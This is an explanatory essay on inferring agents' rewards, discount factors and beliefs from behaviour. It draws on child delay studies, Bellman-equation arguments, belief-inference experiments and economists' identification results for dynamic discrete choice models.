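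Random assignment makes this good evidence that the broken promises caused the shorter waits, though the sample was small. Changed expectations are the most natural explanation, but Kidd and colleagues did not ask the children whether they expected a second marshmallow. The children might instead have been upset or less willing to cooperate with someone who had let them down. The groups did not differ systematically in ratings of contentedness, smiling and fidgeting at the start of the wait, which makes a difference in mood less likely.

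The experiment does not show how much beliefs contribute to differences between children in the ordinary test. Every group had prior evidence about the researcher, so Kidd and colleagues compared their results with those of earlier studies, in which children of similar ages waited about six minutes. They conclude that self-control may still matter, but that it is too early to attribute most of the variation to it.

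A later study of preschoolers, *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions* (2018), did include a baseline group, which waited 734 seconds on average out of a possible 900. In two other groups, someone had failed to keep commitments. Children waited an average of 535 seconds if the outcome had been negative and 394 seconds if it had been positive. The effect was smaller than the one Kidd and colleagues found, but they had compared broken promises with kept ones rather than with a baseline. Broken commitments shortened waits even when the outcome was positive, so disappointment alone is unlikely to explain the effect.

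A promise can also make children wait longer. *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?* (2025) tested children aged five and six online with a partner who was also supposed to wait. The children waited longer when the partner promised to wait than when the partner sounded unsure. The promise may have made the partner seem more reliable, but it may also have made the children feel obliged to do their part, so the experiment does not isolate the role of beliefs.

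### Learning how long to wait

Someone who trusts that a reward will come may not know when. Suppose it usually arrives at a random time in the first four minutes, but takes an hour in one case out of four. At the start, the expected wait is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 60 = 16.5 minutes. After four minutes without a reward, the remaining wait is 56 minutes. So someone may sensibly decide to wait at first and then give up, and an observer might mistake this for a loss of self-control.

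McGuire and Kable (2012), in *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience*, found that people adjust how long they wait based on the delays they have experienced. *Multiple Facets of Value-Based Decision Making in Major Depressive Disorder* describes a task of this kind. Participants can wait for 30 cents or take 2 cents and move on to the next trial. They earn the most in one seven-minute block by always waiting, and in the other by giving up if the money has not arrived by a certain point.

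*The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence* (2017) replicated the finding by assigning people to one of two environments. Participants learned to wait less where giving up brought more reward. By the later part of the experiment, the difference was about 6.5 seconds among participants whom the researchers had also put under stress. The stress did not affect how well people adjusted. Since the environments differed in their delays, these results are good evidence that experiencing delays changes how long people wait. They do not show that impatience outside the laboratory has the same cause.

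People also wait too long. In *When to quit* (2026), a study of persistence and depression, participants would have earned most by giving up after 3 seconds. When they did not quit immediately, the median time to quitting was 4.52 seconds, and even participants in the control group waited 2.2 seconds too long on average. They may have overestimated the chance that the reward was about to arrive, or they may have been reluctant to give up, and we cannot tell which from their waiting times.

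Factors other than expected delays also influence waiting. In *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, Fung, Bode and Murawski (2017) gave 50 participants who had fasted a waiting task with different distributions of delays. During some blocks, participants received water or a caloric drink. They were more likely to quit when the delays allowed a higher rate of earnings, as the belief explanation predicts, because waiting then means forgoing more earnings. But they were also more likely to quit after the caloric drink, which gave them no information about the delays.

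## Can every reward error be written as a belief or discount error?

Not every reward error can be written as a belief or discount error. A change of reward can reproduce the behaviour caused by any change of discount factor or belief, but many reward errors cause behaviour that no change of discount factor or belief can reproduce. The reward function has a separate number for every state and action, and each can take any value. The discount factor is a single number. A belief contains many numbers, but they are probabilities, so changing them only changes how the values of the possible next states are averaged.

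### One discount factor for every choice

A discount error can be converted into a reward error even when rewards can depend only on the state. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that, for any other discount factor between 0 and 1, we can construct a new state-based reward that has the same optimal policies as the original.

Some reward errors cannot be written as discount errors, even when the agent makes only two choices. Suppose an agent takes a reward of 1 now instead of waiting a step for 1.2, but in another state it declines 1 and waits a step for 1.1. Refusing to wait for the 1.2 requires a discount factor γ of at most 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Waiting for the 1.1 requires a γ of at least 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so no single discount factor can explain both choices.

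A reward error can explain both choices. For example, an agent with γ = 0.95 may dislike declining the prize in the first state. A belief error can also explain them, since the agent may doubt that the 1.2 will arrive but trust that the 1.1 will.

Beliefs can imitate any impatience error. An agent with discount factor γ₂ will act as if it had a lower factor γ₁ if it believes that, whatever it does, each step has a 1 − γ₁/γ₂ chance of landing it in one particular state. If that state is the end of the task and worth 0, this is the survival belief from the previous section. In a task that never ends, any state works, because the chance of landing there adds the same amount to the value of every action. So we can write every impatience error as a belief error, and every belief error as a reward error, but the reverse is not always possible.

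### The range of values a belief can produce

In the earlier count for ten states and two actions, the belief had 180 free probabilities and only 20 action values to match, so counting does not rule out a belief explanation. The obstacle is that each probability must lie between 0 and 1.

Keep the reward R and the discount factor γ fixed, and look for a belief that gives the agent a particular table of action values Q. Let V(s) be the largest action value in each state. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

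(Q(s,a) − R(s,a))/γ = Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

The difference Q(s,a) − R(s,a) is the part of the action's value that has to come from the future. Dividing it by γ removes one step of discounting, which leaves the average value that the agent must expect its next state to have. The right-hand side is a weighted average of state values, so it cannot be below the smallest or above the largest. A suitable belief therefore exists only if

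min V ≤ (Q(s,a) − R(s,a))/γ ≤ max V

for every state and action.

If this condition holds, a suitable belief always exists. For a required average x, the agent can believe that the action leads to the best state with probability (x − min V)/(max V − min V) and otherwise to the worst. Each action has its own probabilities, so we can change the agent's belief about one action without changing its beliefs about the others.

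In the prize example, the agent with a penalty of 0.12 values waiting at 0.96. The required average is 0.96/0.9, or about 1.07, which lies between 0 for the end of the task and 1.2 for the larger prize. The formula gives a probability of 8/9, as before. With a bonus of 0.12 instead of the penalty, waiting is worth 1.2, and the required average is 1.2/0.9, or about 1.33, which is more than any state is worth. An agent with correct beliefs is already certain of the best outcome, so no change in belief can raise the value it places on waiting.

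The bonus does not change what the agent chooses, since the agent should wait anyway. But some reward errors lead to choices that no belief can explain.

### Waiting for a smaller prize

Suppose an agent waits one step for a reward of 0.9 when it could take a reward of 1 now. There are no other rewards, and the agent knows that collecting either one ends the task.

If the agent's beliefs are correct, waiting is worth 0.9γ, so γ would have to be more than 1.11 to justify waiting. With different beliefs, the best the agent could expect from waiting is to return to where it started, with the reward of 1 still available, which is worth γ. This is less than 1 for every γ below 1, so no belief about these states makes waiting the better choice with such a discount factor.

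A reward error explains the agent's choice to wait. With γ = 0.9, the agent will wait if it gets a bonus of more than 0.19 for waiting, or if it values the later prize at more than 1.11 instead of 0.9.

A single wait could also be a mistake. For example, a softmax agent with γ = 0.9 and β = 10 might plan as if its later choices will be optimal. It would then wait about 13% of the time if its beliefs are correct, and about 27% if it thinks the reward of 1 will still be there. No belief about these states would make it wait more often than that.

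### Imagined states

A belief explanation becomes possible again if the agent can believe in a better state that does not exist. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that waiting will lead to a prize of 2 instead of 0.9. The table shows what waiting is worth at γ = 0.9 under different beliefs. Taking the small prize immediately is worth 1.

| What the agent expects from waiting | Value of waiting |
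|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The prize of 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Another chance to take the 1 | 0.9 |
| A 20% chance of 2, otherwise 0.9 | 1.008 |

The imagined prize raises the largest state value, which widens the range of action values that beliefs can produce. If we add one imagined state that is good enough and another that is bad enough, every table of action values falls within that range. We can then write every reward error as a belief error at any γ above 0.

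However, the correct reward function covers only real states. An analyst who adds an imagined state must also assign it a reward, so part of this explanation is an assumption about reward.

Beliefs can explain fewer policies when the imagined reward is bounded. Suppose every reward, real or imagined, must lie between 0 and 1, as in the model of Tětek and colleagues. The best imaginable state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, so it is worth 1/(1 − γ), while the worst is worth 0. We can try to explain a policy by supposing that the agent expects the best state after each action it chooses and the worst after any other. The chosen actions are then worth at least γ/(1 − γ), and the others at most 1. If γ is above 1/2, these beliefs explain any policy that picks one action in each state. If γ is below 1/2, no belief can explain an agent that chooses an immediate reward of 0 over an immediate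 reward of 1.

False beliefs about real states can have a similar effect. If the agent thought it could collect the 0.9 at every step forever, it would value that state at 9 and waiting for it at 8.1. The example above excludes this by assuming that the agent knows the task ends. Whether a reward error has an equivalent belief error therefore depends on which beliefs we allow.

### When beliefs make little difference

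When γ is close to 0, the agent gives the future so little weight that its beliefs rarely matter. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.01, everything after the current step is worth at most about 0.01. An action is therefore never optimal if another action's immediate reward is higher by more than this amount, whatever the agent believes.

Raising γ can only add to the policies that beliefs can explain, because an agent with a higher γ can imitate one with a lower γ by believing that each step might send it to a fixed state. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) likewise found, by a simple count, that a longer planning horizon goes with a larger class of policies. This helps explain why an agent that has estimated its transition probabilities from limited data may find a better policy by planning with a lower discount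 factor than the true one, since its estimation errors can then lead it to fewer policies.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that optimal policies are greedy when γ is near 0. But a greedy agent's choices may still depend on its beliefs. If the reward depends only on the current state, all actions there have the same immediate reward. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected reward in the next state, however small γ is, if it is above 0.

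Beliefs also have no effect if all states are equally valuable, which is the case when each action's correct reward is its advantage. A false belief then cannot make a wrong action optimal, although a reward error can.

At γ = 0, beliefs still matter if the reward depends on the next state. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 5 immediately if it wins. An agent that cares only about the current step will buy the ticket if it thinks the chance of winning is above 20%. In general, for such rewards, Q(s,a) must lie between the smallest and largest values of R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) over the possible next states. For the ticket at γ = 0, the range is −1 to 4.

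### Inferring beliefs from a known reward

If we know an agent's reward function and discount factor, its choices can reveal its beliefs. In the prize example, we could vary the immediate prize until the agent switches between taking it and waiting. If it switches at 0.96, it must give the larger prize a probability of 0.96/(0.9 × 1.2) = 8/9. But if we did not know the reward function, we could not rule out the agent with the penalty of 0.12, which also switches at 0.96.

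*Math for AI safety* describes the same technique for an agent choosing between two medical treatments. A hidden condition determines which treatment works, and an experimenter varies the probability of that condition until the agent switches treatments. Since the experimenter knows how much the agent values a cure, they can infer from the switching point how effective the agent thinks the treatments are.

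*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) infers beliefs from ordinary behaviour instead. The method assumes a softmax agent that performs several tasks with different known rewards but has the same belief in all of them. It searches for the belief that makes the observed actions most likely, while requiring the action values for each task to satisfy the Bellman equation.

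The researchers tested the method on simulated users to whom they had given false beliefs. In one test, users moved around a 7-by-7 grid but were wrong about which button moved them in which direction. The method recovered these beliefs more accurately when it had data from more tasks, and when users mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere on the grid. In another test, a simulated user steered an object as if it had no inertia, and the method identified this mistake.

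Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a separate task. The players often crashed, as though they underestimated gravity. The belief that best explained their actions was that the game ran more slowly than it did.

The researchers used this belief to help the players. For each command, their system predicted what the command would do in the slower game, then chose the action that would come closest to producing that result in the real one. With this help, players' rate of successful landings was significantly higher and their crash rate significantly lower. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

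The simulations are good evidence that the method can recover a false belief. The evidence from people is weaker, because nobody knows what the players believed. The assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which could have helped players who understood the physics but reacted too slowly. Slow reactions might also make someone play as if the game were slower.

Even when the reward is known, one task is rarely enough to identify a user's belief about what each action does. Reddy and colleagues note that a belief in which every action leads to the best next state, such as the target, could explain a user's behaviour in a single task. Adding tasks with different targets rules out such explanations, because the same belief has to work for all of them. With ten states and two actions, a softmax policy provides ten independent numbers per task, so recovering all 180 independent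 probabilities of an unrestricted belief would take at least 18 tasks. Nine tasks were enough in the Lunar Lander study because the belief was limited to 100 possible settings of the game's physics. On the grid, Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the belief to next states that some real action could reach, which helped when users had mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere.

The method depends heavily on knowing the reward. It could in principle work without this knowledge, but Reddy and colleagues found that learning the correct belief then usually became too difficult.

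Richens, Abel and colleagues later recovered transition probabilities from agents that can pursue many different goals (*General agents contain world models*, 2025). Their procedure gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and the agent's choice shows which way is more likely to succeed. The estimates improve as the agent handles longer sequences of sub-goals. For an optimal agent and a transition probability of 1/2, the error is at most 0.1 with sequences of 51 sub-goals and at most 0.05 with 201.

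The procedure estimates the true transition probabilities because the proof assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world. If we assume instead that the agent does well according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including any false beliefs. The procedure needs goals that take several steps to reach. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach at the next step, its policy puts no informative bounds on the transition probabilities.

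In professional tennis, Rawat and Rust consider it reasonable to treat the server's reward as known, with 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied how leading players chose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. They estimated that Rafael Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing directions better, if Djokovic did not adapt.

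To find out why servers fell short, Anderson and colleagues inferred what servers believed about their chances with each kind of serve. The inferred beliefs depended on how far ahead servers were assumed to be planning. If servers were trying to win the whole service game, their choices implied beliefs that were too pessimistic given the actual results. In the model that usually fitted best, servers were trying to win only the current point. Anderson and colleagues conclude that false beliefs, rather than an inability to optimise, are the main reason for the poor choices.

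That conclusion depends on the assumed reward. A server might also vary the direction of serves to stay unpredictable in later games, and in a model that counts only the current game, this motive could look like a false belief.

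## Why can choice data alone not fix the discount factor?

The study of tennis servers could infer their beliefs because it treated the reward as known. Economists who study how people choose jobs, crops or medical tests usually know neither the reward nor the discount factor. With enough data, they can measure how often people choose each option in each situation and what tends to happen next. But for every discount factor, some reward function fits these data perfectly. Economists can narrow the range of possible discount factors only by making assumptions about the reward, and most also assume that people's beliefs are correct.

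### Dynamic discrete choice

A dynamic discrete choice model is the economist's version of a softmax agent. Its apparent noise comes from random shocks to the rewards, which the agent sees and the researcher does not. The softmax formula holds exactly if these shocks are independent and follow what statisticians call a type 1 extreme value distribution. Economists usually fix the size of the shocks so that the softmax constant is 1. The smoothed value in the Bellman equation is then

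V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s,a),

where the sum runs over the actions.

Rawat and Rust explain that IRL researchers mainly want to train agents from demonstrations, while economists mainly want to predict the effects of new policies. Their example is Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that economists could not measure the effect of a cut directly from past data. They instead estimated what people want from cars, then simulated what buyers would choose under other tax rates. Such predictions require both the reward and the discount factor, which are not needed to describe past behaviour.

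### Every discount factor fits

In a two-year example, people can take a course or rest in the first year, and half take the course. In the second year, they can work or rest. Of those who took the course, 80% work, compared with 50% of those who rested.

Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between action values, so we set the reward for resting to 0 as a reference point. In the second year there is no future to consider, so the reward for working is the log of the probability of working divided by the probability of resting. This gives ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 for trained people and ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 for untrained people.

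We also need the value of starting the second year trained or untrained. Resting has an action value of 0, so its softmax probability is 1/Σ exp Q = exp(−V), where V is the value of the state. Therefore V = −ln π(rest), which is −ln 0.2 = 1.609 for trained people and −ln 0.5 = 0.693 for untrained people. Training adds the difference, 0.916, to the value of the second year.

Half of the people take the course, so the course and resting must have equal action values in the first year. The reward for the course plus 0.916γ must therefore be 0.

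| Assumed γ | Reward for taking the course |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.458 |
| 0.9 | −0.825 |

All three rows fit the data exactly. People with γ = 0 ignore the second year and don't mind the course, while those with γ = 0.9 dislike the course but take it for what it brings later. A larger sample would not help, because we have assumed that we know the probabilities exactly.

Rust (1994, Lemma 3.3) showed that choice data don't determine a unique discount factor without further restrictions. Magnac and Thesmar (2002, Proposition 2) showed that, for any discount factor, exactly one reward function fits the data once we fix the reward of a reference action. Abbring and Daljord (2019) credit the general result to these two works in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

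Abbring, Daljord and Fedor Iskhakov prove a version of this result in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, which they wrote in 2020 and posted in 2025. Their proof extends the calculation above to any number of periods. In the last period, the choice probabilities give the rewards, and the rewards give the value of each state. Now go back one period. The choice probabilities there give the differences between action values, and we already know the value of each possible next state. Subtracting the discounted future leaves the reward:

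R(s,a) = ln[π(a|s)/π(0|s)] − γ(E[V(s′)|s,a] − E[V(s′)|s,0]),

where 0 is the reference action. With these rewards we can compute the value of each state in this period and go back another. Every step has exactly one answer, whichever γ we chose at the start.

We used almost the same construction to imitate a hyperbolic agent, finding for any γ a reward that reproduced a table of action values. Fixing the reference action's reward makes that reward unique.

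Many economists respond by choosing a discount factor in advance. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) report in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* that most studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99, while those that estimate it often find lower values.

### Holding present reward fixed

To estimate the discount factor, economists look for something that changes people's future prospects but not their present reward. The assumption that it leaves the present reward unchanged is called an exclusion restriction.

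Suppose the people in the example live in town A. Town B offers the same course but has better jobs, so 90% of its trained people work in the second year. Training there is worth −ln 0.1 − 0.693 = 1.609, which is 0.693 more than in town A. In town B, 65% of people take the course.

If the course is equally unpleasant in both towns, the difference in take-up must come from the future. The log odds of taking the course rather than resting are ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.619 in town B and 0 in town A. So 0.693γ = 0.619, and γ is about 0.89.

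Unlike the unrestricted model, a model with an exclusion restriction can conflict with the data. If 80% of people in town B took the course, γ would have to be 2, so at least one assumption would be wrong. But a false restriction can also give a plausible γ. If better teachers in town B raise the reward for the course by 0.2, the true γ is 0.60, and the data would not show the mistake. A wrong assumption about the reference action also changes the result. If trained people in town B get 0.3 more reward from resting than everyone else does, γ is about 0.62.

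Abbring and Daljord give examples of exclusion restrictions from real studies. One uses Medicare Part D, the US programme that insures prescription drugs. In the data, people paid 25% of the cost of their drugs while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, then 100% until it reached $5,726. Someone who ignores the future cuts back only after passing $2,510, whereas someone who looks ahead may cut back earlier. The restriction is that a drug is worth the same to a patient at any spending level below the threshold. Another study found that drivers who earned reward points for buying petrol bought it more often as they got closer to a reward. The restriction in that study is that the number of points does not affect the immediate benefit of filling the tank.

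Abbring and Daljord derive a general equation for such cases. If action a has the same reward in states x₁ and x₂, then

ln[π(a|x₁)/π(0|x₁)] − ln[π(a|x₂)/π(0|x₂)] = γ[G(x₁) − G(x₂)],

where G(x) = E[V(s′)|x,a] − E[V(s′)|x,0]. G(x) is how much more future value the agent can expect from a than from the reference action. The left-hand side is how much more the agent favours a in x₁ than in x₂, and the right-hand side is how much more a improves its future there, multiplied by the discount factor.

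To use the equation, we have to write V in terms of things we can measure. Let m(s) = −ln π(0|s). This is the value of being free to choose in state s, compared with having to take the reference action. The value of the state is then m(s) plus the value of taking the reference action, which has no reward of its own and leads to another state. Repeating this step gives

V(s) = m(s) + γE₀[m(s₁)] + γ²E₀[m(s₂)] + …,

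where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow if the agent keeps taking the reference action, and E₀ averages over them. The researcher can estimate everything in this sum except γ.

### Why one restriction can leave several answers

In the two-town example, V does not depend on γ, because nothing follows the second year. In longer problems, a higher γ makes the agent put more weight on the next state and also changes that state's value. These effects can work against each other, so the equation may have more than one solution.

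Abbring and Daljord give an example with three states and two actions. The agent chooses action 1 with probability 0.50 in the first state, 0.49 in the second and 0.10 in the third. Action 1 has the same reward in the first two states, so the left-hand side of the equation is 0.04. The difference in future gains is about 0.118 when γ = 0.34 and about 0.042 when γ = 0.95, and multiplying it by γ gives 0.04 in both cases. The data therefore fit a very impatient agent and a fairly patient one equally well, each with its own reward function.

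They prove that, under mild conditions, one restriction leaves only finitely many discount factors outside any small interval next to 1. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov later showed that there can be no more solutions than states.

In some problems, only one value of γ solves the equation. In a study by Rust, for example, a manager named Harold Zurcher decides when to replace bus engines. A new engine resets the mileage to 0, so the future after a replacement is the same however worn the old engine was. If replacement is the reference action, its value is the same in every state and cancels out of G, so γ appears only once in the equation. But the restriction would require a bus to cost the same to run at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord consider questionable.

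A second restriction can also help. In one example, one restriction allows discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90 and another allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. Adding noise too small to change any choice probability at the nearest percentage point moved the solutions to 0.16 and 0.91 for one restriction and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other, with none in common. Accepting every discount factor that came close to satisfying both restrictions left two ranges, from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.79 to 0.91.

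All these calculations require the researcher to know the distribution of the unseen shocks. Abbring and Daljord report Norets and Tang's result that if this distribution is almost unrestricted, every discount factor between 0 and 1 is possible again, even if the reward has a simple formula.

### Present bias

Economists often replace hyperbolic discounting with a simpler version called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. An immediate reward has a weight of 1, and a reward t steps away has a weight of βδᵗ, where δ is an ordinary discount factor and β is a present-bias factor, unrelated to the softmax constant. If β is below 1, the agent discounts all future rewards by the same extra factor.

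With present bias, there are two numbers to estimate, β and δ. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov study a sophisticated agent, which correctly predicts that it will also be present-biased later. They prove that for every pair of β and δ, some reward function fits the choices, so they use two exclusion restrictions. If β were 1, they could estimate δ from one restriction and test it with the other. If no single δ satisfies both, a β below 1 may resolve the conflict. But if one of the restrictions is false, the conflict may have nothing to do with present bias.

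Even when both restrictions are true, β and δ are hard to separate. In the next-to-last period, the agent gives the only remaining period a weight of βδ, so its choices can reveal only this product. With three periods, the first-period agent gives the second period a weight of βδ and the third a weight of βδ². It therefore compares those two periods using δ alone, but knows that its later self will compare them using βδ. Only one term in the equations reflects this conflict, and swapping β and δ leaves all the others unchanged.

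Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov simulated 1,000,000 agents with six states and three periods, using β = 0.80 and δ = 0.50. When they used the exact choice probabilities, they recovered both values. When they instead estimated β and δ from each of 100 simulated data sets, the estimates were spread along the curve βδ = 0.40, so the product was fairly precise but the separate values were not. When they fitted a model with ordinary exponential discounting, they estimated a discount factor of 0.40.

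The weight on a reward one step away depends only on the product of β and δ, but two pairs with the same product can give very different weights at longer delays. A reward ten steps away has a weight of about 0.0008 when β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, but about 0.054, almost 70 times as much, when the two values are swapped. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov therefore recommend looking for evidence more closely tied to preference reversals, such as people's willingness to restrict their own future choices.

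### The mammography study

*Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Fang and Wang, 2015) also allows for naivety. Fang and Wang used their model to assess how important present bias and naivety are in women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram, an X-ray that screens for breast cancer. The model has a third parameter, the present-bias factor that a woman expects to have in future. If this lies between her true β and 1, she is partially naive, because she expects some present bias but less than she will actually have.

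Fang and Wang claimed that enough exclusion restrictions identify the reward and all three parameters for almost all data sets that the model can generate. Many later papers cited this result. *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) showed that the proof does not support the claim.

The proof relies on having more equations than unknowns. A theorem then implies that, under a further condition Fang and Wang did not check, no parameter values fit almost every conceivable data set. Fang and Wang reasoned that, since some parameter values must have produced the actual data, those must be the only ones that fit. But the data sets the model can produce are exactly the theorem's rare exceptions, and the theorem does not establish how many parameter values fit those.

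In a simple example from the comment, a model with two unknowns, a₁ and a₂, predicts that three measurements will all equal a₁ + a₂. This gives three equations for two unknowns, and almost no set of three numbers fits the model, because all three must be equal. Yet measurements that do fit determine only the sum. If all three are 5, the unknowns could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 4.

The criticism does not show that the mammography estimates are wrong. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov think the data may well identify the parameters in Fang and Wang's model, but their own method does not readily extend to naive agents. They note that Mahajan and colleagues proved identification for partially naive agents in a three-period model under particular restrictions.

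### Bounds from economic theory

Sometimes a researcher cannot argue that a reward is the same in two states, but can say in which state it should be higher. In the two-town example, suppose the course in town B is longer and so at least as unpleasant as the one in town A. The better future must then account for at least the full difference of 0.619 in the log ratio, so γ must be at least 0.89. If the course in town B were at least as pleasant, γ would be at most 0.89.

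Hao and colleagues use shape restrictions of this kind. Economic theory may imply that a payoff rises with some variable, or that each further increase in the variable adds less to the payoff than the one before. Such inequalities put bounds on the discount factor. Equality restrictions can narrow it to a few values or one. With enough restrictions, a researcher does not have to set the reward of any action to 0.

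Hao and colleagues applied the method to farmers' crop choices in Story County, Iowa, between 2012 and 2023. Rotating crops can improve later harvests, so a farmer's choice this year depends partly on how much future harvests matter. Since fields differ in how regularly farmers rotate their crops, the model allowed for several types, each with its own payoffs and discount factor. In one type, farmers planted corn again about 40% of the time after a year of corn. For this type, assuming that payoffs rise with market profitability narrowed the possible discount factors to between 0.681 and 0.848, all below the range that most studies assume.

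### When beliefs may be wrong

Rawat and Rust present the MDP as the common framework of dynamic discrete choice and IRL. In their MDP, the same transition probabilities describe what the agent expects and what happens. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. It lets them estimate people's beliefs from the data by measuring how often each state follows another. Fang and Wang relax this assumption for a woman's beliefs about her own future choices, but still assume she knows the transition probabilities.

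Without this assumption, an exclusion restriction may no longer identify the discount factor. In the two-town example, everyone who takes the course becomes trained. Suppose people instead believe they will become trained only with probability q. This multiplies the expected gain in both towns by q, so the equation becomes 0.693γq = 0.619, which identifies only the product γq, about 0.893. People with γ = 0.95 who think the course works 94% of the time would behave exactly like people with γ = 0.893 and correct beliefs, and we would infer the same reward for the course in both cases. If we already knew that γ was 0.95, we could solve the equation for q, but we cannot use it to find both.

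Similarly, in the Medicare example, patients who don't know that their share of the cost will jump at $2,510 have no reason to cut back before they reach it. A researcher who assumes they know the rules will conclude that they care little about the future.

False beliefs might also explain some surprisingly low estimates. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov describe a study of margarine purchases that assumed exponential discounting and found a discount factor of 0.41 per week. At that rate, a reward four weeks away has less than 3% of its immediate value. The study's exclusion restriction was that rival brands' prices do not affect how much people enjoy the brand they buy. Rival prices still matter to shoppers who look ahead, because buying one brand now affects which brand they will prefer later. Shoppers would respond weakly to these prices if they were extremely impatient or if they did not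 keep track of them.

Some economists have tried to estimate beliefs and preferences together. *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models* (Kristensen and Zhu, 2026) describes work by An and colleagues (2021) on dynamic discrete choice when people may have false beliefs about transitions between states. With exclusion restrictions and enough variation in choice probabilities, An and colleagues could recover both preferences and beliefs.

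Kristensen and Zhu themselves study people who are unsure what their options are worth and can pay for information. The cost is λ times the amount of uncertainty that the information removes. A person who chooses the best information to buy will pick option j with a probability proportional to

wⱼ exp(vⱼ/λ),

where vⱼ is the option's actual payoff and wⱼ is the overall probability of choosing it, averaged over the payoffs the person thinks possible. This is the softmax formula with an extra weight that depends on the person's prior beliefs. Suppose two options have equal payoffs but weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The person will choose the first 70% of the time. A researcher who left out the weights would infer that its payoff is higher by λ ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85λ.

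Kristensen and Zhu prove that researchers can sometimes avoid this mistake without knowing the prior, even if it is false. With enough variation in the observed factors that influence payoffs, beliefs and information costs, researchers can identify the effects of those factors. If people differ only in ways that researchers can observe, they can identify the prior as well. Otherwise, they have to assume that the prior is not too far from the truth. These results apply to single choices, which involve no discount factor.

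## Which observations would tell the three errors apart?

The three agents in the prize example all value waiting at 0.96, so watching them repeat that choice will never tell them apart. An observer has to change the situation or collect another kind of data. If each agent's error stays the same when the situation changes, two tests are enough to identify all three.

### Two tests on the prize example

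In the first test, the observer guarantees the prize of 1.2. The doubtful agent now knows that the prize will arrive, so it values waiting at 1.08 and waits. The other two agents already knew that the prize would arrive, so they still take the 1.

The second test drops the guarantee, moves the larger prize two steps away and raises it to 1.45. The impatient agent values waiting at 0.8² × 1.45 = 0.928, so it takes the prize of 1. The doubtful agent values waiting at 0.9² × 8/9 × 1.45 = 1.044, and the agent with the penalty for waiting values it at −0.12 + 0.9² × 1.45, or about 1.055, so both wait.

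| Agent | 1.2 after one step | 1.2 guaranteed | 1.45 after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | Takes the 1 (0.96) | Takes the 1 (0.96) | Takes the 1 (0.928) |
| Doubtful | Takes the 1 (0.96) | Waits (1.08) | Waits (1.044) |
| With the cost | Takes the 1 (0.96) | Takes the 1 (0.96) | Waits (1.055) |

No two rows are the same. The second test works for any prize between about 1.39 and 1.56. The doubtful agent stops waiting if the prize is smaller, and the impatient agent starts waiting if it is larger.

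If the agents are noisy, one choice is not enough to tell them apart. With β = 10, the impatient agent waits about 33% of the time in the second test and the other two wait just over 60% of the time, so the observer would need dozens of repetitions. But repeating the test can change the doubtful agent, because it may learn from every prize that arrives.

### How the tests can fail

The second test assumes that the agent doubts the prize only once, however long the wait. If the agent sees a 1/9 risk of losing the prize at each step, it values waiting at 0.9² × (8/9)² × 1.45 = 0.928, the same as the impatient agent does. The test also assumes that the agent incurs the 0.12 penalty only when it declines the first prize. If the penalty recurs at each step, waiting is worth −0.12 − 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.9² × 1.45, or about 0.947. The agent with the penalty then takes the 1 in both tests, and the observer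 would call it impatient.

The first test can fail too. A doubtful agent may not believe the guarantee, in which case it would take the 1 and look impatient. Similarly, children who had seen a researcher break promises were less willing to wait for a second marshmallow. A reward function can also treat a guaranteed prize differently from one without a guarantee. If an agent dislikes declining a prize only when the alternative has no guarantee, it will wait in the first test and appear to have had a false belief.

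Each test therefore assumes that a particular part of the agent stays fixed and extends to the new situation in a particular way. More tests can check some of these assumptions. For example, testing a third delay could show whether a penalty of the same size appears again. But if the penalty may differ at every delay, the result at one delay can't be used to predict the result at the next.

### Watching an agent in several environments

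Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out when observing the same reward function in two environments is enough to recover it. They studied softmax agents that allow for the noise in their later choices. In a single environment, we can choose any function v of the states as the agent's value function, and exactly one reward will then fit its policy:

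R(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

With ten states, this leaves ten numbers free. A second environment gives another expression for the same reward, with ten new unknown state values. Setting the two expressions equal gives one equation for each state and action, so with two actions there are 20 equations for 20 unknowns. These equations can't determine the reward completely, because adding a constant to every reward never changes the agent's choices. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments "value-distinguishing" if they differ enough to identify the reward up to this constant.

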